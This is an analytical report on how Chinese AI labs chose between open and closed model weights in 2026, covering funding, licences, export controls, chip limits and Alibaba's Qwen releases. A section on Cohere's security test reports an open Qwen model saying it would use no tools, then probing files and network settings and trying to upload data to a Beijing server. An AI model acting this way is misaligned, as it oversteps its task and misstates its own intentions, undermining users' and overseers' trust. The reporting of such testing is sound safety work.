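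In October DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion from backers including Tencent, according to *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026). Other accounts put the total at up to $15 billion, or at about 100 billion yuan, which is nearly the same. The round would be one of the largest private funding rounds of any AI company.

ChinaTalk had argued in April that Chinese labs were closing models because they raised so much less money from investors than American labs did. DeepSeek's funding round is evidence against this as a general rule, since investors were willing to put billions into a lab that gives away its weights. They may expect it to start charging later. Peng also noted that DeepSeek was hiring heavily for a team working on elastic computing, which adds and removes servers as demand changes. DeepSeek may therefore be preparing to sell more access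 to models it hosts.

### Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent

These three companies have their own cloud services and popular apps, so they depend less than start-ups do on free downloads to reach customers. All three have still published some language models.

Baidu came closest to publishing its best model. In June 2025 it released its ERNIE 4.5 family under Apache 2.0, including a model with 424 billion parameters. That November it launched ERNIE 5.0 as a closed, hosted model, several months before Alibaba did much the same with Qwen3.6-Plus.

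ByteDance kept the models behind its Doubao chatbot closed but published smaller ones. Seed-OSS-36B, released in August 2025 and also under Apache 2.0, has 36 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single powerful machine. According to Peng, ByteDance added Doubao 2.1 Lite, a model for office work, to its product Doubao Work in October 2026.

Tencent is harder to classify. It published Hunyuan-Large, with 389 billion parameters, in November 2024, while selling other Hunyuan models as a service. The reader who commented on Kimi's price rise also listed an open preview of Hunyuan 3 among the releases of late April 2026. That comment is weak evidence, because it gives the wrong licence for DeepSeek V4. If it is right about Hunyuan 3, Tencent was opening a new generation of models in the same month that Alibaba closed its flagship Qwen models.

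Tencent's investment in DeepSeek suggests another reason Tencent may not mind which model is most successful. It can build DeepSeek's open models into its own apps and profit from the apps.

### Going closed, a mixture, or one exception

Three descriptions of the change were in circulation by the end of April:

- ChinaTalk's headline announced that China's AI companies were "going closed source".
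- A comment under that article called the closures the first blip in a "long, slow transition" to a mixture of open and closed models. A later reply attributes this view to "Nathan", evidently Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models.
- Thorbecke (2026), in *Why China Can’t Quit ‘Open’ AI*, a column for Bloomberg Opinion, argued that Alibaba's shift did not represent the rest of China "just yet".

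The table is current as of early December 2026. For Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent, it lists the main product line instead of a single model.

| Lab | Latest flagship | Weights | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max | Closed | None |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | For K3, large hosts need an agreement |
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro, August version | Open | MIT |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.4 | Promised | For GLM-5.3, the largest hosts must pass a review |
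| MiniMax | M3 | Open | Businesses whose products earn over $20 million a year need permission |
| Xiaomi | MiMo-V2.5-Pro | Open | MIT |
| Baidu | ERNIE | Main models closed | Apache 2.0 for ERNIE 4.5 |
| ByteDance | Doubao | Closed | Apache 2.0 for Seed-OSS |
| Tencent | Hunyuan | Mixed | Varies by model |

"Going closed" turned out to be a poor forecast. K2.6 and V4 both came out in the second half of April, Xiaomi opened its flagship days later, and Alibaba itself published Qwen3.8-Max in August. ChinaTalk was right that the labs needed more revenue, but several found ways to get it while still publishing their weights.

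Thorbecke was right that most labs would not follow Alibaba "just yet." But Baidu and ByteDance were already selling closed flagships, and Z.ai and Xiaomi had each closed a model in the weeks before Alibaba did.

The idea of a mixture of open and closed models fits the table best, but it is also the easiest to satisfy, since Alibaba had been releasing both since at least 2024. The claim of a slow transition is easier to test, and the releases after April don't show a steady movement towards closed weights. The licences show more of a shift towards restriction. Moonshot went from a rule about displaying a name to one about signing an agreement, and Z.ai went from the MIT licence for GLM-5.2 to its own terms for GLM-5.3. Brand said in July that MiniMax's licences had also been growing more restrictive, although M3's terms are milder than M2.7's.

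Whether a company publishes its largest model seems to depend more on what else it sells than on the date. Baidu and ByteDance can run a closed flagship on their own clouds and bring it users through their own apps. Moonshot has neither on that scale, so it needs other companies' servers and the publicity from offering its model for download. Alibaba fits this pattern least well. It has the largest AI cloud in China and so the most to gain from keeping its models closed, yet it released an open flagship in August before keeping the next one closed in November.

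## Government policy on open models and on chips

The Chinese and US governments also affect which models Chinese labs publish. The Chinese government praises open source, but in October 2026 it proposed export controls that would require labs to have a licence, granted automatically, to publish their most advanced models. The US government limits the chips that Chinese labs can use to train models and serve customers.

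### What Beijing says about open source

In March 2026, China's legislature approved the outline of the Fifteenth Five-Year Plan, the country's economic programme for 2026 to 2030. In ChinaTalk's translation, the outline calls on the country to "promote open-source system construction and improve open-source operating mechanisms". The line doesn't mention AI and could just as well refer to operating systems or databases.

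Party outlets use "open-source" even more loosely. In a People's Daily commentary, the political scientist Zheng Yongnian applied the term to Chinese modernisation itself, meaning that China shares its approach to development for the benefit of others. In July, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, wrote that China wanted to explore "another order" by building an open-source AI ecosystem (Lim and Wen, 2026, *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world*). Such broad language doesn't oblige Alibaba to publish anything, though it may make a highly public retreat from open models politically awkward.

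President Xi Jinping applied the idea to AI on 17 July, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He urged countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" (Xi 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*), the only mention of open source in the official text. He then called for laws, monitoring and early-warning systems to prevent malicious use and keep AI under human control.

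Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China still found the line notable. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Schaefer noted speculation that Chinese labs would soon have to stop publishing weights because training was getting more expensive and powerful open models more dangerous. Schaefer thought Beijing wasn't ready to give up open models, since cheap ones could make other countries dependent on Chinese technology.

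### Money

Xi's pledges were for AI users in other countries, and none included money for Chinese labs to publish weights. He promised developing countries 5,000 training places, cooperation centres with six international groupings, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries.

In April ChinaTalk wrote that officials had started putting "open source" in policy documents but that money to support it "hasn't materialized". The state's spending on chips doesn't favor open models either, because cheaper chips help labs with closed models just as much.

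American accounts sometimes make the policy sound more deliberate than it is. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, concluded on 23 March that China had gone "all in" on open-source AI. Its evidence was mostly what the labs were doing, and a week later Alibaba released Qwen3.5-Omni without publishing the model's weights.

### From closed-door talks to a draft rule

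In June, Chinese officials began talks under the Ministry of Commerce on whether to restrict advanced models, including open ones, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. The options ranged from simple registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai were among the companies involved. FDD (2026), a policy brief from a Washington think tank, reported that the ministry had also considered harsher criminal penalties for distilling Chinese models.

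China's Ministry of Commerce published a much milder proposal on 16 October. *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), or Announcement No. 48, a joint announcement with the science ministry, proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports, 23 of them in AI. Two lawyers who took part in the consultations said some of the AI controls had changed after the first draft and that the published version reflected many of the companies' concerns, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026).

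A large model would be restricted if it met any one of three tests, which Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) takes from the annex:

- its training used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export

The first test would cover few Chinese models if only pre-training counted. A common estimate of pre-training operations is 6 × active parameters × training tokens. DeepSeek V4-Pro, with 49 billion active parameters, would need about 340 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations, more than nine times what Alibaba used for Qwen3. The estimate excludes later stages such as reinforcement learning, which can add many more operations.

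The other two tests matter more. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, and Qwen3.8-Max, with 2.4 trillion, both exceed the size limit. A smaller flagship could fall under the top-ten test at release but not six months later, when better models have pushed it down the rankings.

For a model that meets one of these tests, the rules would depend on how it reaches foreign users.

| How the model reaches users abroad | Treatment under the draft |
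|---|---|
| API, app, website or online software | Not an export |
| Lightweight version on the user's device | Not an export |
| New release of the weights | Automatic licence |
| Installation on the developer's own cloud abroad | Can qualify for an automatic licence |
| Other local installation abroad | Licence required |
| Weights already public | Outside the rules |

China's draft export controls would ban the export of models that are trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law, and offered as a service. They would also ban the export of technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology for finding security flaws, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). This could cause problems for labs with open models, because a good coding model can do some of both. The controls would not affect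 GLM-5.3, which is very good at finding flaws, because Z.ai had already published it. They might affect GLM-5.4, whose weights Z.ai has promised but not yet released.

Under the rules as written, selling access to a closed model is slightly easier than publishing it. The difference is small if automatic licences work as the ministry describes and exporters can proceed almost as soon as they report. But a licensing system gives officials advance notice of each major release, and they could tighten it later without a new law.

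### Registration so far

The proposal's registration requirement took effect immediately. From 16 October until the final list comes into force, companies have to register before they export any of the listed technologies. The requirement covers licensing Chinese technology for use abroad. The ministry asks for the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value. These questions make sense for a sale between two companies but are hard to answer for an open model that anyone can download.

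Registration doesn't seem to have slowed the labs much. On 22 October, six days after the announcement, Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights". That wording probably overstates what they obtained, because registration is not a licence. MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 October only that it had registered some of its models for open release and overseas licensing. It published the weights of M3.1 Flash the same day.

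Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is as large as K3, about two weeks later. It presumably had to register too.

The ministries took comments until 15 November. They had not published a final list by 28 October.

### ChinaTalk's forecast

When Alibaba and Z.ai closed models in the spring, ChinaTalk predicted that Beijing would probably not do much about it. It did not expect subsidies for open models.

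The forecast has held up well on money. It also seems right about closed models, since the October draft leaves API sales alone and Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed in November, four months after Xi's speech. Alibaba could hardly have kept it closed if Beijing had told its largest labs to publish their flagships. The speech may have prompted Alibaba's promise, made within two weeks of it, to release the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, but Moonshot had just launched K3, which gave Alibaba a commercial reason to respond.

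ChinaTalk did not foresee that the government might act on open models out of caution. Schaefer came closer in July, predicting more testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies could publish. The draft singles out advanced models and would require registration and licences, but its published terms include no testing requirement.

### American limits on chips

In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips and of the machines for making them (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, *Beyond DeepSeek*). Japan and the Netherlands have also tightened their rules on chipmaking equipment, according to *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), from the Bank of Finland's research institute, BOFIT. The equipment restrictions make it harder for Chinese manufacturers to produce substitutes for the restricted chips.

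Chinese labs have adapted to the chip shortage, which Alvin Wang Graylin called "a managed condition rather than a crisis" in Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. The labs still want more high-end chips, and their engineers spend time making models run on Chinese ones.

Chinese labs have also been able to get around the controls by renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad, such as in Malaysia, instead of importing them. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Beijing's draft would make it easy for Chinese companies to run their own computing centres abroad, but they would still need to obtain the chips.

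The new rule will probably affect open and closed models differently. If Z.ai rents foreign servers to run its closed GLM-5-Turbo, a Chinese company is buying computing power, but when the American host Fireworks runs the open GLM-5 for an American customer, no Chinese company is using the chips. If the rule is read this way, publishing a model's weights lets it run on hardware that its developer may not be able to buy or rent.

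### Serving customers and paying for training

A chip shortage reduces the revenue a lab loses by releasing a model openly, because the lab couldn't serve every customer anyway. But the shortage also makes each training run more expensive, so the lab has more need to charge for the model.

An example with invented figures shows when each matters. Suppose worldwide demand for a model would keep 15,000 chips busy, and each busy chip brings in $1,000 a month, whoever owns it. If the weights are open, the developer serves 30% of the demand, or 4,500 chips' worth. Other hosts serve the rest and pay the developer 30% of their revenue from it.

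| Developer's chips for serving | Closed | Open, hosts pay 30% | Open, hosts pay nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | $4.0 million | $7.3 million | $4.0 million |
| 14,000 | $14.0 million | $7.7 million | $4.5 million |

With 4,000 chips, the developer sells everything it can produce whether or not it releases the weights, so releasing them loses it no sales, and a licence fee nearly doubles its revenue. With 14,000 chips, it earns far more by keeping the model closed. The example assumes that prices stay the same. If the other hosts had plenty of spare chips, prices would probably fall, which would make open release less attractive.

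Training costs increase a lab's need for revenue, but they don't change this comparison, because a lab with few chips may raise more from an open model with a paid licence than from a closed one. Open release can also make training cheaper, because labs can build on one another's work. Luong argues that this is how Chinese labs have stayed close to the frontier with limited computing power.

The start-ups' behaviour is stronger evidence for the serving effect. Moonshot and Z.ai both needed money for training, and Moonshot also had too few chips to serve everyone who wanted K3. Both companies still published weights, but tried to raise the money through stricter licences and a share of cloud companies' sales.

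Chip limits explain much less about Alibaba's decisions. It was short of chips when it published its flagship in August, and its supplies were still uncertain when it kept Qwen4-Max closed in November. A tight supply should have made outside hosts more useful to it. But a large cloud company may accept a queue because it can reserve scarce chips for the customers who pay most, and those customers have a reason to wait for a model they can't get elsewhere.

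## Alibaba opens one flagship and closes the next

Alibaba released three more flagships after April. It kept Qwen3.7-Max closed, published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max in August, and kept Qwen4-Max closed in November. It cut its prices when it released Qwen3.8-Max and again when it released Qwen4-Max.

| Model | On sale | Weights | Price per million input tokens | Price per million output tokens |
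|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 20 April | Closed | $1.30 | $7.80 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | By early June | Closed | $2.50 | $7.50 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 3 August | Open from mid-August | $2.00 | $6.00 |
| Qwen4-Max | 16 November | Closed | $1.50 | $4.50 |

These are list prices outside China. The April prices come from a forum comment, so the apparent jump in the input price between April and June is less certain than the later cuts.

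### Qwen3.7-Max

Qwen3.7-Max handled only text, and Alibaba did not disclose its size or design. It scored 56.6 on the Artificial Analysis index, just behind the leading American models. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* called it the smartest Chinese language model at the time by that measure.

The model used about 97 million output tokens on the index's tests, compared with an average of 35 million for other models. At Alibaba's price, that output costs about $730, compared with $260 for 35 million tokens. Its hallucination rate on a test of factual knowledge was 23%, the lowest of the frontier models, partly because it declined to answer more than half the questions.

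On 16 July, Moonshot, a smaller Chinese company than Alibaba, launched Kimi K3, which it was about to give away. Kimi K3 was better than the closed flagship Alibaba was charging for.

### Qwen3.8-Max

Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8, its answer to K3, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 19 July, three days after K3's launch. The Qwen team called the model "second only to Fable 5", Anthropic's best public model at the time, and promised to publish the weights. Constantin (2026), in *Alibaba says Qwen3.8 is the world’s No.2 AI model*, pointed out that the team had shown no benchmark results. Alibaba's shares still rose as much as 5.4% the next day.

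The model went on sale on 3 August. Alibaba said it would release the weights the next week, Zhang (2026) reported in *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models, lowering costs for global developers*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times. Alibaba released them on 12 or 13 August, along with the weights of a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B.

Alibaba's own scores only partly support the claim to second place. On the model's download page, the Qwen team compares it with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 28 tests. Qwen3.8-Max won 13, lost 14 and tied one. Alibaba designed four of the tests it won and one of those it lost. Without those five, OpenAI's model was ahead by 13 to 9. Qwen did better on Arena, a ranking run by an outside company, where it placed behind only Anthropic's Claude models.

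The gain over Qwen3.7-Max was large. On DeepSWE, a software engineering test, the score rose from 21.6 to 56.6.

### What Alibaba published in August

The downloadable model, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active. Each layer has 512 experts and routes each token to 10 of them, plus one that is always active.

People who download it get less than Alibaba's paying customers do.

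| | Downloaded weights | Hosted Qwen3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Text | Text and images |
| Reasoning before each answer | Always on | Can be turned off |
| Context | 262,144 tokens, extensible to about a million | A million tokens by default |
| Built-in tools | None from Alibaba | Included |

These differences partly protect Alibaba from other companies that host the model. A company that downloads the weights can compete with Alibaba for coding work, but not for customers whose agents have to read screenshots. In February, Alibaba had reserved fewer features for its hosted version of Qwen3.5.

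The August licence for Qwen3.8 is also stricter than the Apache 2.0 licence for Qwen3.5, February's open flagship. Vercel, an American company that resells access to models, describes the new licence as "not unrestricted" because model providers with earnings above a certain threshold face additional terms. Cloud companies therefore have to check the terms before they sell Qwen3.8, which they did not have to do with Qwen3.5. Moonshot had put a similar kind of clause in its licence for K3 about two weeks earlier.

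### The hardware it needs

At two bytes per parameter, the weights would take up 4.8 terabytes, about six times as much as February's flagship. Most users will need a version that stores each weight in 4 bits, or half a byte. That reduces the total to about 1.2 terabytes, or 150 gigabytes per chip in an eight-chip server.

vLLM's *Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B*, a guide from the developers of a widely used program for running models, describes such a setup with eight of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. It gives a speed of 304 output tokens per second for one user. The guide also includes a command for spreading the model over 16 chips in two machines. The chipmaker AMD has made its own 4-bit copy, and AMD's *Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B-Quark-MXFP4* gives instructions for running it on eight AMD chips.

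As with Kimi K3, renting a server saves money only for heavy users. Assuming the same rent and request size, a user breaks even at about 30,000 requests a day at Alibaba's August prices. That rises to more than 110,000 if Alibaba has already stored 90% of the input, because it charges only $0.25 per million tokens for stored input.

Companies that run the model themselves are more likely to do it for privacy or fine-tuning.

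### Qwen3.8-Flash

Alibaba announced and opened a much smaller model, Qwen3.8-Flash, on 26 August. According to 第一财经's *阿里千问发布Qwen3.8-Flash模型* (2026), the main network has 125 billion parameters, of which 6 billion are active for each token. Another 51 billion are in a table where the model looks up short sequences of tokens, which takes very little computation. At half a byte per parameter, the whole model would take about 88 gigabytes.

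It was also cheap to use as a service. Alibaba announced prices of 1 yuan per million input tokens and 3 yuan per million output tokens, and by the next day it was charging 0.8 and 2.7 yuan, according to 界面新闻's *Qwen3.8-Flash上线千问AI平台* (2026). Input to Qwen3.8-Max cost 12 yuan per million tokens in China, 15 times as much.

Bloomberg's *Alibaba Releases Smaller, Cost-Effective Qwen AI Model* (2026) presented Flash as a way to attract more users worldwide. Flash also gave outsiders an early look at the design of Qwen4. Qwen3.8-Max was a scaled-up version of the Qwen3.5 design from February, while Flash used a new one. Alibaba said the new design and training changes had cut training costs by nearly 90% compared with Qwen3.7-Plus, a closed model.

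In April, Alibaba released no open successors to its models with 122 billion and 397 billion parameters. Flash later filled the first gap, as it is about the same size as the smaller model. The larger one still had no close open replacement, because Qwen3.8-Max is six times its size. Alibaba seems to have kept models of around 400 billion parameters for paying customers. 凤凰网科技's *阿里发布Qwen3.8-Flash，开源下一代Qwen4模型架构雏形* (2026) describes Qwen3.7-Plus as three times the size of Flash, which would be about 375 billion parameters.

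### Qwen4-Max

Alibaba opened a limited preview of Qwen4-Max on 11 November and put the model on general sale five days later. It has 2.4 trillion parameters, like its predecessor, but uses only 71 billion for each token. It accepts text, images and video, and up to a million tokens of context.

The model is available only through Alibaba's API, subscriptions and apps. *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, notes that Alibaba's announcement did not mention publishing the weights of Max. Alibaba has therefore not ruled out publishing them, but with Qwen3.8-Max it promised the weights before the model went on sale.

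Alibaba did promise smaller open models. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reported that they would be available "soon", and 钛媒体's *阿里正式发布Qwen4* said that small and medium-sized versions would come out one after another. At least one, Qwen4-35B-A3B, appeared in December.

Qwen4-Max was competitive with the best models, but not clearly ahead of them. It came first on 4 of the 16 benchmarks Alibaba published, while Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3.1 led on the other 12. On DeepSWE it scored 75.7, just above Opus 5.5 at 74.2. Kimi K3.1, which anyone could already download, scored 67.2 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, well above Qwen4-Max at 48.5, according to Stan.

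### Why the closed model costs less

Alibaba priced its closed flagship, Qwen4-Max, 25% below the open Qwen3.8-Max for both input and output. Both prices are also lower than Moonshot's for the open Kimi K3.1 Pro, which are $2 for input and $10 for output.

A more efficient design probably explains much of the cut. Qwen4-Max uses 25% fewer active parameters than its predecessor, so it needs less arithmetic for each token. It also needed 24 to 35% fewer tokens per task on Work360, Alibaba's internal test of office tasks.

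The average cost of a task on that test fell from $4.43 to $1.67, or 62%. A 25% price cut and the saving in tokens would reduce the cost by only 43 to 51%, so the rest presumably comes from stored input, which now costs 70% less. In China, the cost fell from 26.58 to 11.16 yuan, or 58%, according to TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026).

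Alibaba may still have closed the model to make more money, despite the lower price. Suppose, for illustration, that customers buy half their use of an open model from other hosts. At $6 per million output tokens, Alibaba would receive an average of $3 per million used across all hosts, ignoring licence fees. With a closed model at $4.50, it would receive the full $4.50, so its revenue would rise unless total use fell by a third or more. The list price is therefore a poor guide to Alibaba's motives.

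Alibaba had also cut the price in August, when it opened the model. Prices fell with each new generation, whether or not users could download the models.

### Whether earlier flagships were open

Alibaba has released six Max models since January 2025: Qwen2.5-Max, Qwen3-Max, Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, Qwen3.7-Max, Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen4-Max. Only Qwen3.8-Max had open weights, and Qwen wrote in August that it was bringing a Max-class model to open release "for the first time". The claim in the summary of Stan's article on Qwen4-Max that its weights stay closed "unlike earlier Qwen flagships" is therefore wrong for most of the Max line.

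The statement is partly right if "flagship" means the best Qwen model at a given time, whatever its name, because the best model was open for part of 2025 and arguably again in February 2026. But the August release was an exception to Alibaba's usual practice, which the company mostly returned to with the November closure.

Some observers had read much more into the August release. On 4 August, 第一财经 announced in a headline that the strongest models no longer had to be closed. Qwen3.8-Max remained Alibaba's flagship for 105 days.

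### Why Alibaba opened Qwen3.8-Max

Alibaba has not publicly explained either decision in detail. In August, Qwen mentioned how widely developers had adopted its previous open models, but did not say why it was adding a Max model to them. The explanations below are inferences that reporters and analysts have made, or that are based on the timing.

Most outside accounts attributed the release of the weights to Kimi K3. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* describes it as Alibaba's answer to Moonshot. The timing fits, and so does the team's claim that the model is second only to Fable 5, which implies that it is better than K3. Alibaba could not have trained a model of this size in three days, so K3 can explain only why it published the weights, or why it announced the model when it did.

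K3 also left Alibaba with less revenue to lose from opening Qwen3.8-Max, because developers who could get K3 from any host had little reason to pay extra for a closed Qwen model of similar quality. Alibaba could win back some of the attention Moonshot was getting by publishing the weights.

Political encouragement is harder to assess. There is no evidence that officials asked Alibaba to publish anything, and at most Xi Jinping's call for open source probably made the decision a little more attractive. Alibaba previewed the model two days after his speech, at the same conference, where a promise of open weights suited the occasion. State media approved. Zhang's article quoted telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, who said that closed models are products while open ones create ecosystems, and that open models embed Chinese technology in the work of developers abroad.

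The age of Qwen3.8-Max's design may also have mattered, though this is more speculative. It was the last large model to use the old design. By August Alibaba had a much more efficient one almost ready, and it published Flash within two weeks of the Max weights. Other hosts would have to run 95 billion active parameters per token, while Alibaba would soon need only 71 billion for a better model.

### Why it closed Qwen4-Max

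Competition from Moonshot alone can't explain why Alibaba opened one flagship and closed the next. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro by 5 November, less than two weeks before Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max. If an open Kimi model had forced Alibaba to open its flagship in August, a better one should have forced it to open Qwen4-Max too.

Revenue is the most likely reason for the closure. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* suggested this motive for the spring's closed models, and it fits Qwen4-Max better because an outside host with the weights would get the same saving from the cheaper design and could match Alibaba's lower prices.

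The revenue motive was just as strong in August, however, so it doesn't explain why Alibaba opened Qwen3.8-Max. Alibaba may have treated that release as an experiment and decided that it cost too many sales, but the company has published no evidence of this.

China's draft export rules are a weaker explanation, since they did not stop Moonshot from publishing K3.1 Pro, which is larger.

### Alibaba's safety statements

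Alibaba did talk about safety when it launched Qwen4-Max. According to Stan, it said it had kept training data for defensive cyber work, such as finding and fixing software flaws, but removed data meant to make the model better at attacks. It also added safety training to reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It described these measures as features of the model and did not give them as reasons for withholding the weights.

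Removing attack data, as Alibaba did, is useful preparation for an open release, and Moonshot did something similar before it published K3.1 Pro. If the removal worked, Alibaba had less reason to keep the model closed.

Safety training is easier to undo once people have the weights. A company worried that its model could help someone make a biological weapon would therefore have a good reason to keep the weights on its own servers. Alibaba may have had that concern, but it hasn't said so.

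### Cohere's report on an open Qwen model

On 26 October, three weeks before the launch, the Canadian AI company Cohere reported in *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* that an open Qwen model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, had tried to send a file to Beijing during a security test. The model was apparently the downloadable version of Qwen3.8-Flash.

Cohere had asked the model to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads, a task from a Microsoft benchmark. In its reasoning, the model wrote that it would not use any tools. It then listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer programs the machine had, and read its network settings. Finally, it tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage address in Beijing. The upload failed because Cohere was running the model in a sandbox with no internet connection.

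This happened in fewer than one in 100,000 calls. When Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a normal detection rule. But a service that handles 10 million agent actions a week could see up to 100 such calls, according to Reuters' *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026).

To find out what triggered the behaviour, Cohere gave the model the beginning of a network command and let it write the rest. Constantin (2026), in *Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*, reports that in 23 to 36% of attempts, the model tried to contact an address from which cloud servers fetch their temporary access keys. When Cohere added the option that saves a download to disk, the share of completions with a web address rose from 4% to 92%. Critics objected that this method steers the model towards the behaviour. That is a fair objection to the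 percentages, but it doesn't explain the original upload attempt, which Cohere said occurred without such steering.

Cohere could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training. Outside researchers thought it was more likely left over, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026), which summarises TechCrunch's reporting. Developers train agents by having them perform thousands of tasks on simulated computers. If Alibaba's simulations used its own cloud storage, the model could have learned to upload files there. After Cohere released its records, one early sceptic found strong evidence that Qwen can invent suspicious web addresses, but none that Alibaba had planted a back door.

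Cohere also had a commercial interest in the story. It sells its own models to companies and governments that want an alternative to foreign AI, and it was setting up a cybersecurity business. But it published its records and a script so others could try to reproduce the behaviour.

Alibaba does not appear to have replied. Reuters could not reach the company outside business hours on the day of the report, and Bot Mutiny noted the next day that neither Cohere's post nor TechCrunch's article included a response.

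The report probably had little to do with the decision to close Qwen4-Max. Alibaba began previewing the model 16 days later, and closing the weights would not fix the problem. An agent program carries out the model's commands on the user's machine even when the model runs on Alibaba's servers, so a hosted model could attempt the same upload. Alibaba could correct a hosted model for every customer at once, but not copies people have already downloaded. But outsiders would find it harder to investigate a closed model as thoroughly as Cohere investigated this one.

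## What the closures did to the use of open models

Alibaba's closures in April 2026 did not visibly slow the use of open Qwen models. Downloads kept rising, and developers kept uploading their own versions. But these download and upload counts come mostly from small models, many of them old, so they would barely change even if nobody who wanted an open flagship could get one. The closures mattered most to people who run models too large for a personal computer, and public statistics hardly cover these users.

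### Three ways to count use

No single figure covers everyone who uses an open model. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who tracks the available figures closely, calls them "incredibly imprecise" (Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*). Three measures come up most often.

| Measure | What it counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads | Requests for a model's files on Hugging Face | Automated systems fetch the same files again and again |
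| Derivatives | Uploaded models whose makers name another model as the base | Leaves out everything people keep private |
| Tokens on OpenRouter | Text that models process for one marketplace's customers | Leaves out models people run themselves or buy elsewhere |

Download counts are the easiest measure of use to misread. Many software teams run automatic tests whenever a programmer changes the code, and each test may download the model again. If every test does, a team that runs 50 a day adds about 18,000 downloads a year, while a bank that downloads the model once for 10,000 employees adds one.

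Derivative counts show that someone worked with a model, though sometimes very little. Many derivatives are copies in GGUF, a file format for running compressed models on ordinary computers. The Qwen team made only 54 of the 28,531 GGUF copies of Qwen models that Hugging Face found, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026).

OpenRouter's token counts are the closest measure of actual use. But its customers are mostly developers who like to switch between models, and they may not resemble companies that buy directly from Alibaba or run a model on their own premises.

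### Before April

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models from November 2023 to March 2026, just before the closures, so it serves as a baseline. For the period up to July 2025, Lambert and Brand used monthly download figures from Hugging Face for the leading developers and removed abnormal spikes. After that, they used their own program to record every model's download total each day. They left out image generators and the small models that search engines use to compare texts, because these can dominate the totals but have little to do with progress in AI.

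| Developers' region | Downloads by March 2025 | Downloads by March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 97 million | 1.15 billion |
| United States | 177 million | 723 million |
| Europe | 65 million | 163 million |

Chinese models overtook American ones in downloads in late July 2025. Qwen accounted for 942 million of the Chinese downloads, or about four-fifths. The share of new derivatives based on a Qwen model rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. The February figure may have been unusually high, because Alibaba had just released Qwen3.5. Lambert and Brand put the normal share since May 2025 at 40% or more.

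Qwen was much less important on OpenRouter. Chinese models had 72.7% of the tokens among leading open models in January 2026, up from 2.8% fourteen months earlier. DeepSeek had 31.1% and Xiaomi 27.2%, which leaves at most 14.4% for Qwen and all other Chinese families combined. OpenRouter provided data on only the ten most used open models each month, which probably undercounts Qwen because its users are spread over dozens of models, but Qwen was still clearly stronger in downloads and modified versions than in paid use by the token.

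### After April

Hugging Face's summer report, released on 14 August, covers January to July, so four of the seven months came after the first closures. Qwen had 2.045 billion downloads in that period, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's (China Daily's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026)). The monthly average of 292 million is nearly twice what Lambert and Brand recorded for Qwen in February. Growth probably explains part of the difference, and models that they excluded may explain another part.

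Developers also kept building on Qwen. Hugging Face, as quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives, 2.6 times as many as for all of Meta's models, and found that 180 to 210 were being added a day. By the autumn report, on 30 November, the total had passed 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026). That is an increase of 150 to 200 a day since the summer, depending on the exact dates of the two counts. If the closures put developers off Qwen, the effect was too small to see in these counts.

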